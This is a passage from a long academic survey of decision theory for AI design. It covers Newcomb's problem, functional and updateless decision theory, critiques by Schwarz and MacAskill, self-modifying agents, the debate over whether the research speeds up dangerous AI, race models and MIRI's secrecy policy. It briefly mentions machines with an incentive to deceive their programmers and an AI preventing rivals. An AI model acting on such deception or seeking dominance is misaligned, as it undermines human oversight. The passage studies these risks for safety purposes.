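
0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

A *two-boxer* always gets the $1,000 but finds the million only if the predictor has made a mistake:

1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000

The one-boxer does better on average even against a poor predictor, provided she is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

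Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends taking both boxes, because the agent gets $1,000 more that way whether or not the million is there. An evidential decision theorist takes only one box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million.

Suppose the designer accepts causal decision theory and writes the program a day before the predictor examines it. Her choice of program causes the prediction, so by her theory the one-boxer is worth $990,000 and the two-boxer $11,000, and she builds the one-boxer. When it leaves the $1,000 behind, she can consistently think that it is acting irrationally and that she was right to build it. If the predictor had already filled the boxes when she started work, her program could not affect their contents, so she would build the two-boxer instead.

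Philosophers had noticed this gap long before anyone applied it to machines. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that people who act rationally in such problems do worse for it. Derek Parfit held that, under a correct theory of rationality, it could be rational to become disposed to act against that theory. David Gauthier drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 1986, and judged an agent's disposition to choose by how well it served the agent.

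### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He gave only hints about his own alternative to the two standard theories, withholding the rest to test other researchers. Wei Dai combined his own idea with a guess at Yudkowsky's and published *updateless decision theory* in 2009. Functional decision theory belongs to the same family.

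A follower of functional decision theory treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. Likewise, an accurate model of the agent in the predictor's mind will produce the same output as the agent. So when the agent imagines taking one box, she also imagines that the predictor's model produced that choice and that the million is there.

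Her reasoning differs from evidential reasoning in the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer, which develops in 99 per cent of people with the lesion and 1 per cent of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion.

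All three theories maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities. In the table, p and q are whatever credences the agent starts with.

| Theory | Chance of the million with one box / both boxes | Choice | Chance of escaping cancer if she smokes / refrains | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.99 / 0.01 | one box | 0.108 / 0.892 | refrain |
| Causal | p / p | both boxes | q / q | smoke |
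| Functional | 0.99 / 0.01 | one box | q / q | smoke |

The lesion does not model the agent's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist regards its link with smoking as a mere correlation.

The causal designer also wants an agent that takes one box and smokes. Programming the agent to take one box changes the prediction, but programming it not to smoke would not remove a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a causal agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the prediction, but would reject a commitment not to smoke because it would not improve her health. In these two problems, functional decision theory recommends the acts that a causal decision theorist would program in advance.

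Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal decision theory makes mistakes that have nothing to do with earlier commitments. Suppose Death can perfectly predict whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will meet him there. For one dollar, the man can buy a random coin, which Death cannot predict, and flip it to choose the city. This would give him an even chance of surviving, which is worth $1,000,000 to him. But if he follows causal decision theory, he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he calculates that the better city already gives him at least an even chance of surviving. He refuses the coin, although he knows that he will die without it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied that most causal decision theorists would not accept that their theory goes wrong in such familiar cases.

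### Blackmail and the engineer

Schwarz refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, and Schwarz then published his objections, several of which concern blackmail.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish a damaging secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she has a 0.0009 chance of wrongly expecting payment from someone who would refuse. An agent that pays always faces blackmail and loses $1,000. An agent that refuses loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. A designer who acts in advance therefore saves $100 on average by building the agent that refuses. If the chance of a mistake were above 0.001, the designer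 would do better to build one that pays.

Functional decision theory recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer even after the demand has arrived. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the victim can no longer avoid the blackmail and must choose between losing $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

Schwarz then asks what it means for one kind of agent to do better than another. If both agents are already facing blackmail, the causal agent does better. If we also count how often each kind of agent faces blackmail, the functional agent may do better. He compares this second measure to that of an engineer who wants to build an agent with the highest lifetime utility. Even this engineer might reject functional decision theory, for instance if somebody had set out to punish its followers.

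Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best in every environment. They claim only that theirs appears to do best in *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They could not define this class exactly. One of their difficult cases is a game in which players lose if they act the same way as a copy of a particular agent that follows their theory. That agent always loses, while others may win. Schwarz adds that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome depends partly on a box's contents, which the agent cannot control.

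In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He believes his father faced the same decision and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so the theory tells him to have them. But an engineer who cared only about the man's welfare would not make him disposed to have children, because his disposition cannot affect what his father did.

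A commenter objected that if fathers and sons always chose alike, every ancestor would need the same reason, and the story would have no consistent beginning. Schwarz replied that the story required only that the father's choice be likely to agree with the son's.

Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about other people. He illustrates this with a prisoner and her clone, who reason alike. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish causal agent confesses, because that shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does. But an agent who cares about the clone's years in prison as much as her own looks at the total. If the clone stays silent, they serve ten years between them if she confesses and two if she doesn't. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence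 is therefore never worse and may be much better. Likewise, an agent with enough pride would rather be exposed than pay a blackmailer.

This approach uses the utility function to get results that Yudkowsky and Soares get from the decision rule. It suits a designer who wants the machine to care about others for its own sake, but she must then accept how those concerns affect its other choices. A proud machine may also refuse a reasonable settlement. Schwarz admits that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. That claim is more convincing for people than for programs, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it in advance to predict its choice.

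### Judging acts and choosing procedures

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse a *criterion of rightness*, which determines which acts are right, with a *decision procedure*, which an agent uses to choose. Thoma draws much the same distinction between assessing an action and guiding it.

Causal and evidential decision theory are usually criteria for evaluating acts. MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares are instead comparing procedures when they praise their theory because its followers get more utility over their lives. He proposes applying causal decision theory to acts and dispositions separately. It can then be rational to become someone who cooperates, even if a particular act of cooperation is irrational. A designer who follows causal decision theory takes the same position when she builds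 a one-boxer.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered that the institute's researchers were mainly interested in the criterion of rightness. Yudkowsky and Soares do present functional decision theory as a principle for action, and they claim that it tells an agent to choose what it would have been best to commit to in advance. They therefore deny that the questions of what an agent should do and which agent to build have different answers. An argument about which machine earns more does not establish this, because causal decision theorists agree about the earnings and still reject the act.

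MacAskill's bomb example makes the disagreement harder to avoid. An agent can take the left box or pay $100 to take the right one. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent finds a bomb in the left box and a note explaining that she expected it to take the right one. Functional decision theory still recommends taking the left box, so the agent would burn to death to save $100.

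A designer who chooses before the prediction, though, has good reason to build an agent that always takes the left box. That agent saves $100 with near certainty, and its risk of burning is one in 10^24. An agent that always pays would be better only if burning were worse than losing 10^26 dollars. But if the agent can see a bomb in the left box, MacAskill thinks taking that box is plainly wrong. He holds that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each act must choose the act with the best outcome.

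Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, replied to MacAskill that a decision problem should include a way for agents to get into it. He argued that we should judge a policy by its expected utility before the agent sees anything, in which case the bomb counts for only one trillion-trillionth of the total. MacAskill worried that this ignores evidence. Someone who initially expected to prefer an avocado sandwich, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should surely choose hummus. Demski answered that the best policy in advance was to choose whichever sandwich she turned out to like, so his standard also recommends hummus.

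Demski's standard resembles Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality, which ranks programs by their expected results before they run. It is a natural standard for a designer, who has to write the program before the machine observes anything, but that does not make it the right standard for an agent who has already seen the bomb. The example also doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation showed the agent, which a designer would need to know. If it showed an empty left box, the best machine would take the left box when it saw no bomb and the right box when it saw one.

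Functional decision theory is incomplete even as a guide to design. MacAskill imagines a predictor who relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. The predictor has no model of the agent's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist apparently should take both boxes. If the predictor instead relies on the country where a machine was made, the designer can't change the prediction by rewriting the program, so the designer also prefers a machine that takes both. But if the predictor relies on the machine's past choices, the designer can change the prediction by building a machine that takes one box, whereas functional decision theory, as MacAskill reads it, still favours taking both.

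MacAskill concludes that the answer to "what should we code into an AI?" will be much messier than any of the three theories and depend on the world and the agent's computing resources. This seems right, and it agrees with the work on bounded optimality. A designer who knows how others will predict her machine can compare programs directly, without first choosing a general theory.

### Impossible suppositions

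A direct comparison of programs also avoids the hardest technical problem for functional decision theory. Suppose the theory's function outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent must suppose that the same function outputs "two box", which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption, so the agent could prove both that the opaque box would be empty and that it would be full. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to reason from such suppositions is an open problem.

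Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes. Such agents are possible, even if she isn't one. A designer can easily suppose this, because she could write either a one-boxing program or a two-boxing program.

MacAskill raises a related problem about which systems compute the same function. One calculator shows 7336, and a foreign one shows −7336. Both compute the same sum if the minus sign marks positive numbers in the foreign country, but not if it marks negative ones. He argues that nothing in the machines themselves determines which reading is correct, so it may also be indeterminate whether a predictor computes the same function as the agent.

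*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) still presses the objection about impossible suppositions, asking how other mathematical facts are supposed to change along with the algorithm. Defenders of functional decision theory often reply that causal decision theory has the same problem, since it also evaluates acts that the agent's program rules out. The paper rejects this reply on the grounds that causal decision theory holds fixed only what does not depend causally on the act, and need not also hold fixed the initial conditions that determined a different act.

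*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there may be no fact about which decision theory is best, and it lists eight things that the question could mean. In Newcomb's problem, if a miracle changed the agent's choice at the last moment, the prediction would stay the same, so taking both boxes would pay more. If we ask instead which agents in fact end up richer, one-boxers do. What programmers should write is a third question. On this view, once somebody has said exactly what she wants from a decision theory, nothing remains to dispute. That is too strong for designers, who may still disagree about what their machine will encounter, but it explains why they don't have to settle the philosophers' question first.

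### Can a machine repair its own decision theory?

A flaw in a machine's decision theory would matter less if the machine could replace the theory. In a 2018 online discussion, Michael Cohen gave a probability of over 99 per cent that a superintelligent agent using causal decision theory would turn out well for humanity if it had the right goals. Such an agent could notice that others were exploiting it and change its own program. Yudkowsky denied that changing the program would remove the weakness.

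Suppose a machine that follows causal decision theory can rewrite itself on Tuesday. It will face Newcomb's problem twice, with predictors who are each 99 per cent accurate. The first predictor examined the machine on Monday and predicted how it would rewrite itself. The second will examine it on Wednesday. On Tuesday the machine reasons that it can affect Wednesday's prediction but not Monday's, so it programs itself to take one box from the second predictor and both boxes from the first. Its expected total is $990,000 + $11,000 = $1,001,000. If a person had designed it before Monday to take one box each time, its expected total would have been $1,980,000.

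Yudkowsky and others call the resulting program "son of CDT", after the usual abbreviation for causal decision theory. It has the advantages of commitment only where the causal machine could still affect other agents' predictions when it rewrote itself. The machine has no reason to make further changes, because by its own standard they would gain nothing.

Yudkowsky's example was the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other can accept the division or leave both with nothing. Suppose the second player is a functional agent that predictably rejects any offer below $9.99. A causal agent offers $9.99 and keeps one cent, because one cent is better than nothing. It also expects the functional agent to reject lower offers from any successor it builds, so it gains nothing by building one that makes them. Yudkowsky concluded that causal agents and their successors would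 lose every contest of this kind.

Cohen doubted that the functional agent could identify a causal agent's successors. He argued that almost any later machine might descend in some way from a causal decision theorist, even a functional agent built by a person who had one as an ancestor. If the functional agent treated some of these machines fairly, the causal agent would build one of those. Yudkowsky replied that the successor was a particular algorithm with definite properties. Linda Linsefors asked how the functional agent would learn the successor's history, which the successor would have good reason to hide. Her objection is strong because the exploitation depends on what the functional agent knows.

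Cohen also argued that for the outcome to be secure, the first very powerful machine would have to prevent any rival from appearing. With no rival, it would not need a better decision theory. The importance of decision theory then depends on how many powerful agents there will be, so the argument is less reassuring to anyone who expects several.

Even Yudkowsky thought designers could plausibly use a causal agent for a first, limited task that prevented a disaster, if the agent considered only things nearby in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field and could not freely modify itself. He considered a causal agent unsuitable for the more ambitious project of determining and carrying out what humanity would want on reflection.

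In a later online discussion of why the Singularity Institute had given decision theory such priority, one participant compared decision theories to values, in that intelligent agents need not converge on the same one. A causal agent, for example, would turn itself into a different kind of agent than an evidential agent would. If that is right, intelligence alone won't guarantee that a machine ends up with the theory its designers would have wanted. The participant suggested building machines that avoid acting on decision theories people might reject on reflection.

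Another participant replied that decision theories do partly converge. Two agents that start with different credences will often come to agree as evidence accumulates, but an agent that gives a hypothesis zero probability can never learn that it is true. Likewise, a causal agent can learn to cooperate only with those copies of itself that its present commitment will affect. On this account, designers could let the machine correct much of its own decision theory, but they would still have to choose a starting point from which it could reach the theory they want.

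### Leaving the philosophy to the machine

Designers might instead have the machine work out what they would think. On Arbital, Paul Christiano suggests replacing a utility function over possible worlds with one over actions, where the value of an action is how good he would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. A machine facing Newcomb's problem would then estimate whether its designer would, after enough thought, approve of taking one box or two. The designer wouldn't have to define expected utility for the machine beforehand, and the machine could act with suitable caution while it was uncertain about the designer's answer.

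Christiano argues that this removes the need to commit to a philosophical theory, though not the need for algorithms that can reason about consequences. The proposal also relies on reflection reaching an acceptable answer. Schwarz and Yudkowsky have each thought about these problems for years and still disagree, so a machine might learn a different decision theory from each of them.

Dai went further and thought an AI should ideally do good philosophy before devoting superhuman amounts of computation to anything else, because any decision theory people gave it might contain a flaw that others could exploit. He thought the computation would be better used to look for such flaws than to act on the theory.

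Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of delegation in 2012. He was sceptical of any proposal to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its designers could not answer themselves. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would produce the right answer, and he thought that someone who had the procedure could probably find the answer with little computing power. He compared such proposals to a program that needed a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

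The objection is strong against a programmer who claims to have written down a method for solving philosophy. It is weaker against a machine that learns to reason about philosophy as people do, since people make some progress without first specifying a method. But the machine's designers would still need a way to tell a good answer from one that is persuasive but wrong.

Dai thought bad philosophy by an AI was a serious risk, and expected subtler mistakes than choosing causal decision theory. Suppose two machines are about to divide $10, and the first simulates the second at length to find out what it will accept. The second then has a reason to commit beforehand to rejecting anything below $9.99, because it expects the first to discover the commitment and give in. The first machine could therefore weaken its bargaining position while still working out how it should bargain.

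## Whether the research helps those who would build dangerous systems, 2011–2018

Dai also worried that his own research might help people build dangerous machines. In 2011 the Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on which technologies humanity should speed up or slow down. In an online discussion of the workshop's report, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, Dai wrote that he had "mostly stopped" working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI.

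*Friendly AI* means a very capable system whose values are compatible with human values. *Unfriendly AI* means an equally capable system without such values. It can harm people without being hostile.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai had set out updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which can read its own source code and a string of data holding its memories and observations. He treated the universe as a program that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places, such as the machine and a predictor's simulation. The algorithm works out how the whole program would run under each possible output, then gives the output with the highest expected utility.

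Dai's main example was counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the machine for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the machine $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. The machine starts with $100 and sees the coin land heads.

A machine that conditionalises on heads gives tails a probability of zero, so it refuses to pay. Dai's algorithm still counts both outcomes of the coin toss, which is why people came to call the theory *updateless*. If the predictor is always right, a machine that pays on heads ends with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. A machine that refuses has $100 either way. Even with a poor predictor, paying is better if it raises the chance that she expects payment by more than one percentage point.

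McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a revised version of the theory:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a plan that assigns an output to every possible input, E ranges over the possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the machine follows f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The machine finds the best plan before it considers any input, then follows that plan. Russell and Subramanian's formula for the value of a program has much the same form, but in their case the designer does the calculation.

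*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry, gives a safety reason for wanting such a theory. Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads, although beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. A machine whose choices conflict with what it would have agreed to earlier has an incentive to rewrite its own program, which is risky.

But removing that incentive would also make a machine with harmful goals more stable, because U can be any utility function. A commenter on Dai's post compared an AI without the right goals to engineering software given a random building plan, which can powerfully solve a problem nobody needs solved. Dai listed two open problems for his design. The first was how the machine should estimate the consequences of its choices when it can't prove them. Any builder could use a solution to that. The second was how to translate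 human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. A careless builder has less use for a solution to this problem, since she can give the machine a crude goal instead.

### Dai's reasons for stopping

Dai thought that builders might need to get decision theory "right enough" to produce some kinds of viable unfriendly AI, particularly those not modelled on the brain. He believed that AIXI would fail because its decision theory was wrong, and that the people trying to make it practical hadn't noticed. For example, a machine that, like AIXI, ignores the effect of losing a circuit in its own hardware may disable itself before it does much harm. Correcting this flaw makes the machine more durable, whatever its goals are.

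He also thought his choice mattered more than one person's usually does, because he and the people he was arguing with made up a large share of everyone trying to get decision theory right for AI. If they stopped, progress might slow noticeably.

In a related discussion Dai explained why researchers could not keep to the safe problems. Working out what humanity would want on reflection seems to require understanding preference, which leads to decision theory and then to the question of how to reason under mathematical uncertainty. Even if the first researchers were careful, their publications would interest others who might publish dangerous results, for example to gain an academic reputation. The only safe topics he could see within friendly AI were ethics and the study of how philosophy works, and he doubted that more spending could speed up work on them.

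Research was also hard to stop once it was under way. Dai admitted that he was having trouble stopping even his own. Someone later noticed that he was due to attend one of the institute's workshops and asked whether he was adding fuel to the fire. He replied that he was human, had conflicting motivations, and was curious where the participants would take decision theory.

He did not want the work to end permanently, but he hoped that people would first develop whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) or a way to make humans more intelligent. He thought that unenhanced humans had only a tiny chance of building friendly AI, even with a complete decision theory, because so many other problems would remain. If he was right, even a slight increase in the chance of unfriendly AI arriving before emulation would make the research harmful overall.

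### The replies

The institute disagreed at the time and regarded decision theory as a part of AI research to accelerate. One participant praised Dai's prudence but thought some lines of work might help friendly AI more than unfriendly AI. Nesov argued that decision theory couldn't be separated from the theory of friendly AI, because it clarifies what beliefs and decisions are and where in a person to look for preferences. He wrote that they would automatically lose if everyone stopped.

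Nesov also distinguished the risk of catastrophe in a given period from the risk that it ever happens. If catastrophe is otherwise inevitable, research that adds a small chance of avoiding it is worthwhile, even if the research also brings catastrophe closer. He recalled putting the chance that anyone would ever build friendly AI at about 5 per cent if people worked on it before brain emulation, and 3 per cent if they didn't.

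Both men thought an early success unlikely, so their disagreement depended mostly on what would happen if emulation came first. Suppose the research adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance that friendly AI arrives first and 2 points to the chance that unfriendly AI does, so the chance that emulation arrives first falls by 2.5 points. If emulation would lead to a good outcome half the time, the research adds 0.5 points to the chance of a good outcome through friendly AI but removes 1.25 points through emulation. If emulation would lead to a good outcome only a tenth of the time, the research removes 0.25 points and is worth doing. The research breaks even if emulation would lead to a good outcome a fifth of the time.

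Dai was hopeful about emulation because whoever led in it would have time to think and no strong reason to rush into building AI. He thought friendly AI was much harder to build than unfriendly AI, so a careful group would need a large advantage to build it first, but might have to win the race for emulation by only a small margin. Nesov replied that careless projects would get the same extra thinking time, and that a careful group was unlikely to beat them all. Neither had much evidence, and both were forecasting the effects of a technology that didn't exist.

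As a compromise, Nesov suggested working on decision theory without publishing the results. Dai answered that this would lose some of the benefits of the work and that secrets are very hard to keep, so even secret research might do more harm than good. Nesov didn't want secrecy immediately. He thought their ideas were still too weak to be dangerous, and that a closed project would probably never get started unless an open one first attracted talented people. Dai objected that open research would by then be hard to stop, so they would have to stop encouraging it well before the closed project began.

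### A careful builder and a careless one

A simple model shows when research that helps everybody is harmless. Suppose a careful builder needs 12 more years to build her AI. During that time she must also do 10 years of safety work, which hiring more people wouldn't shorten. She turns the AI on when both are finished. A careless builder needs 15 more years to build his AI and does no safety work.

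| Effect of new research | Careful builder finishes in | Careless builder finishes in | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 15 years | Careful |
| Saves both 2 years of construction | 10 years | 13 years | Careful |
| Saves both 6 years of construction | 10 years | 9 years | Careless |
| Saves both 6 years of construction, and 4 years of safety work | 6 years | 9 years | Careful |
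| Saves only the careful builder 6 years of construction | 10 years | 15 years | Careful |
| Saves only the careless builder 4 years of construction | 12 years | 11 years | Careless |

If the research saves both builders two years, the order in which they finish and the gap between them stay the same, but everyone else has 10 years to prepare instead of 12. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness* distinguishes the order in which technologies arrive from how soon they arrive, and notes that a later date helps if other people are already working to reduce the risk. Governments could use those two years to write rules, and the researchers Dai hoped would develop emulation could use them for that work.

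A larger saving changes which builder finishes first, even though it helps both equally, because the careful builder still has to complete her safety work. In this example, the careless builder finishes first if the saving is more than five years. Research that takes four years off the safety work raises that limit to nine. So besides asking whether decision theory speeds up both builders, we need to know what safety work would delay the careful one and whether the same research shortens it.

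The builders in the table never react to each other, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) choose how much safety to give up. Each team has some ability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

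Two teams in a race might each regard the other's success as no better than a disaster. If their abilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and neither knows its own, both choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 1/2. If abilities range only from 0 to 0.5, a small cut in safety is more likely to decide the race, so both teams choose 1/4 and the chance of disaster rises to 3/4. Adding the same amount to both teams' abilities doesn't change these results. By this reasoning, however, a published theory would increase the danger if it mainly helped weaker teams catch up.

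Information about the race can also be dangerous. When abilities range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if each team knows its own ability, and is also 2/3 if both teams know each other's as well. This is a reason to keep quiet about progress, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. The result is a weaker reason to withhold technical ideas, because the model doesn't include them.

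### The 2018 nondisclosure policy

By 2018 the institute, now called MIRI, had adopted something close to Nesov's compromise. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), it announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI compared the results its work might produce to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and spreading it widely would not speed up AI. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. MIRI wanted to share any result like interval arithmetic as widely as possible. It was much less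 sure about sharing results like probability theory, and thought it would be hard to tell in advance which kind a result would be.

The other reasons were more practical. MIRI's researchers reported that in public work they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Under the new policy they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. MIRI also wanted to spend less time explaining half-formed thoughts, which it didn't expect to be of much use to outsiders. The researchers' reports are good evidence that they felt freer, but don't establish that the closed work produced better results.

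MIRI expected substantial costs:

- It would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.
- Outside researchers would learn less from its work, and it would get less criticism from them.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved money.
- Keeping secrets would itself take effort and strain relationships.

In the table, secrecy helps when only the careful builder gets the result. But MIRI aimed to pass its understanding on to whoever eventually built advanced AI, so secrecy could help only if a careful builder received the results in time. MIRI left open sharing a result with selected groups, and acknowledged that waiting would give others less time to build on it and make independent discovery more likely. Secrecy also left outsiders without the evidence to judge whether the research was dangerous or useful.

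### A test by symmetry

MIRI conceded that machine learning researchers weren't using functional decision theory or logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. This counts against the fear that the research helps people build dangerous systems as well as the hope that it makes systems safer. A theory too abstract to help anyone build a safe system is presumably too abstract to help anyone build a harmful one. Critics who dismiss decision theory as useless for safety therefore can't also call it dangerous without explaining the difference. Nor can its supporters assume it is harmless if they expect it to be vital for safety.

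A careless builder may get by with part of a theory, while a careful one needs all of it and much more. If a safe system requires solving ten problems and a dangerous one requires solving only three of them, then solving those three is enough for the careless builder but leaves the careful one with seven. This is the most persuasive version of Dai's concern, since he thought friendly AI would still be a long way off even with a complete decision theory.

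The difference could also favour the careful builder. MIRI pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without any model of intelligence, and thought that people could similarly reach advanced AI by repeatedly making small improvements to systems they didn't understand. A careless builder could then do without the theory, but abstract work would be more like interval arithmetic, because a careful builder who wants to know what her machine will pursue may need it.

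Finally, a theory that is too abstract to apply now can become useful later. The history of probability theory makes this a reasonable worry, but only if there is enough time to find the applications. MIRI accepted that if existing methods were already close to producing advanced AI, its research was less likely to speed up anyone's work on AI, and most of its value would have to come from helping people deal with the systems those methods produced.

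## Theory as understanding and not as blueprint, 2014–2026

In 2014, four years before it stopped publishing most of its results, MIRI explained why it expected abstract research to help. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out a programme of *agent foundations*, research that seeks a mathematical understanding of agents, mainly to make advanced AI safe. They called a smarter-than-human system *aligned* if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Since then, defenders of the programme have mostly said that they want to understand such systems rather than design one. Critics doubt that a mathematical theory of rationality will help much with either.

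### Why theory should come first

Soares and Fallenstein compared their project to computer chess, and wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a famous chess-playing "automaton", could not be a mere machine. He reasoned that each step of a calculating engine necessarily follows from the last, but no chess move necessarily follows from a position. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal chess program that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers need the idea of it to explain why a shortcut, such as looking six moves ahead and counting the pieces, should work.

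Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing a machine was not enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that a search program they were using to evolve an oscillating circuit had turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The program would not have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the parts its designers thought relevant. A machine more inventive than its designers could surprise them in more dangerous ways after passing every test. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted designers to know exactly what problem a machine is meant to solve, and exactly why they should expect the machine to solve it. Designers cannot know the second until the machine exists, but Soares and Fallenstein thought that people could start working on the first straight away.

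They also restricted the programme to problems that people cannot safely leave to AI. A machine with poor vision could help to improve computer vision, and most goals would give it a reason to. But people should not rely on a machine with an incentive to deceive its programmers to design machines without that incentive. Christiano disagreed that decision theory, one of the programme's main topics, is a problem that people cannot safely leave to AI. He proposed on Arbital to let a machine work out what its designer would think about it.

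Soares and Fallenstein admitted that their results might help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but they expected the results to matter more for aligned ones.

### Agents in the world and their successors

AIXI stands outside its environment. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to state the problem an agent faces when it is part of its environment. That requires specifying which worlds are possible, how probable each is at the start, and how to score the agent. Solomonoff had specified all three, but only for a predictor outside the world. For an agent inside the world, the only possible worlds are those that contain the agent, and nobody had worked out how to describe that set or rank the worlds in it by simplicity.

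Scoring is difficult even for a simple goal. Suppose a designer wants a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. The machine may later model the world with a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects. Someone then has to determine which patterns in the new model count as diamond, or the machine's goal will no longer refer to anything in that model.

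Researchers in the programme also study how a machine could trust a smarter successor. A ferry scheduler about to install an improved version of itself can't check what the new version would do in every situation, because otherwise the new version wouldn't be any smarter. It has to rely on general reasons. It might infer that the successor's reasoning is sound because its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A scheduler that acts only on formal proofs therefore can't approve a successor that uses the same axioms. It could approve one with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

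Practical machines will not rely on formal proof for most of their decisions, but Soares and Fallenstein gave two reasons to think this obstacle was more than an artefact of the model. Versions of it had reappeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability, and something close to proof might be desirable before a machine made a dangerous change to itself. They reported only partial solutions.

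The remaining topics included how to choose among actions that a deterministic program will not take, how to build machines that let people correct them, and how to make machines learn human values. Several of these problems depend on *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box whose complicated mechanism drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every lever in the box and still not know where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long.

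### Logical induction

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about provable mathematical claims. A coherent reasoner must give a probability of 1 to everything that follows from what she is certain of. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it.

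*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the programme's clearest finished result. It describes a computer program that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises those probabilities each day as a slow theorem prover supplies new proofs.

Their standard for good probabilities comes from betting. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so a probability of 0.5 means a price of 50 cents. *Traders* are programs that read the prices and place orders. The time each trader takes to work out its orders on day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

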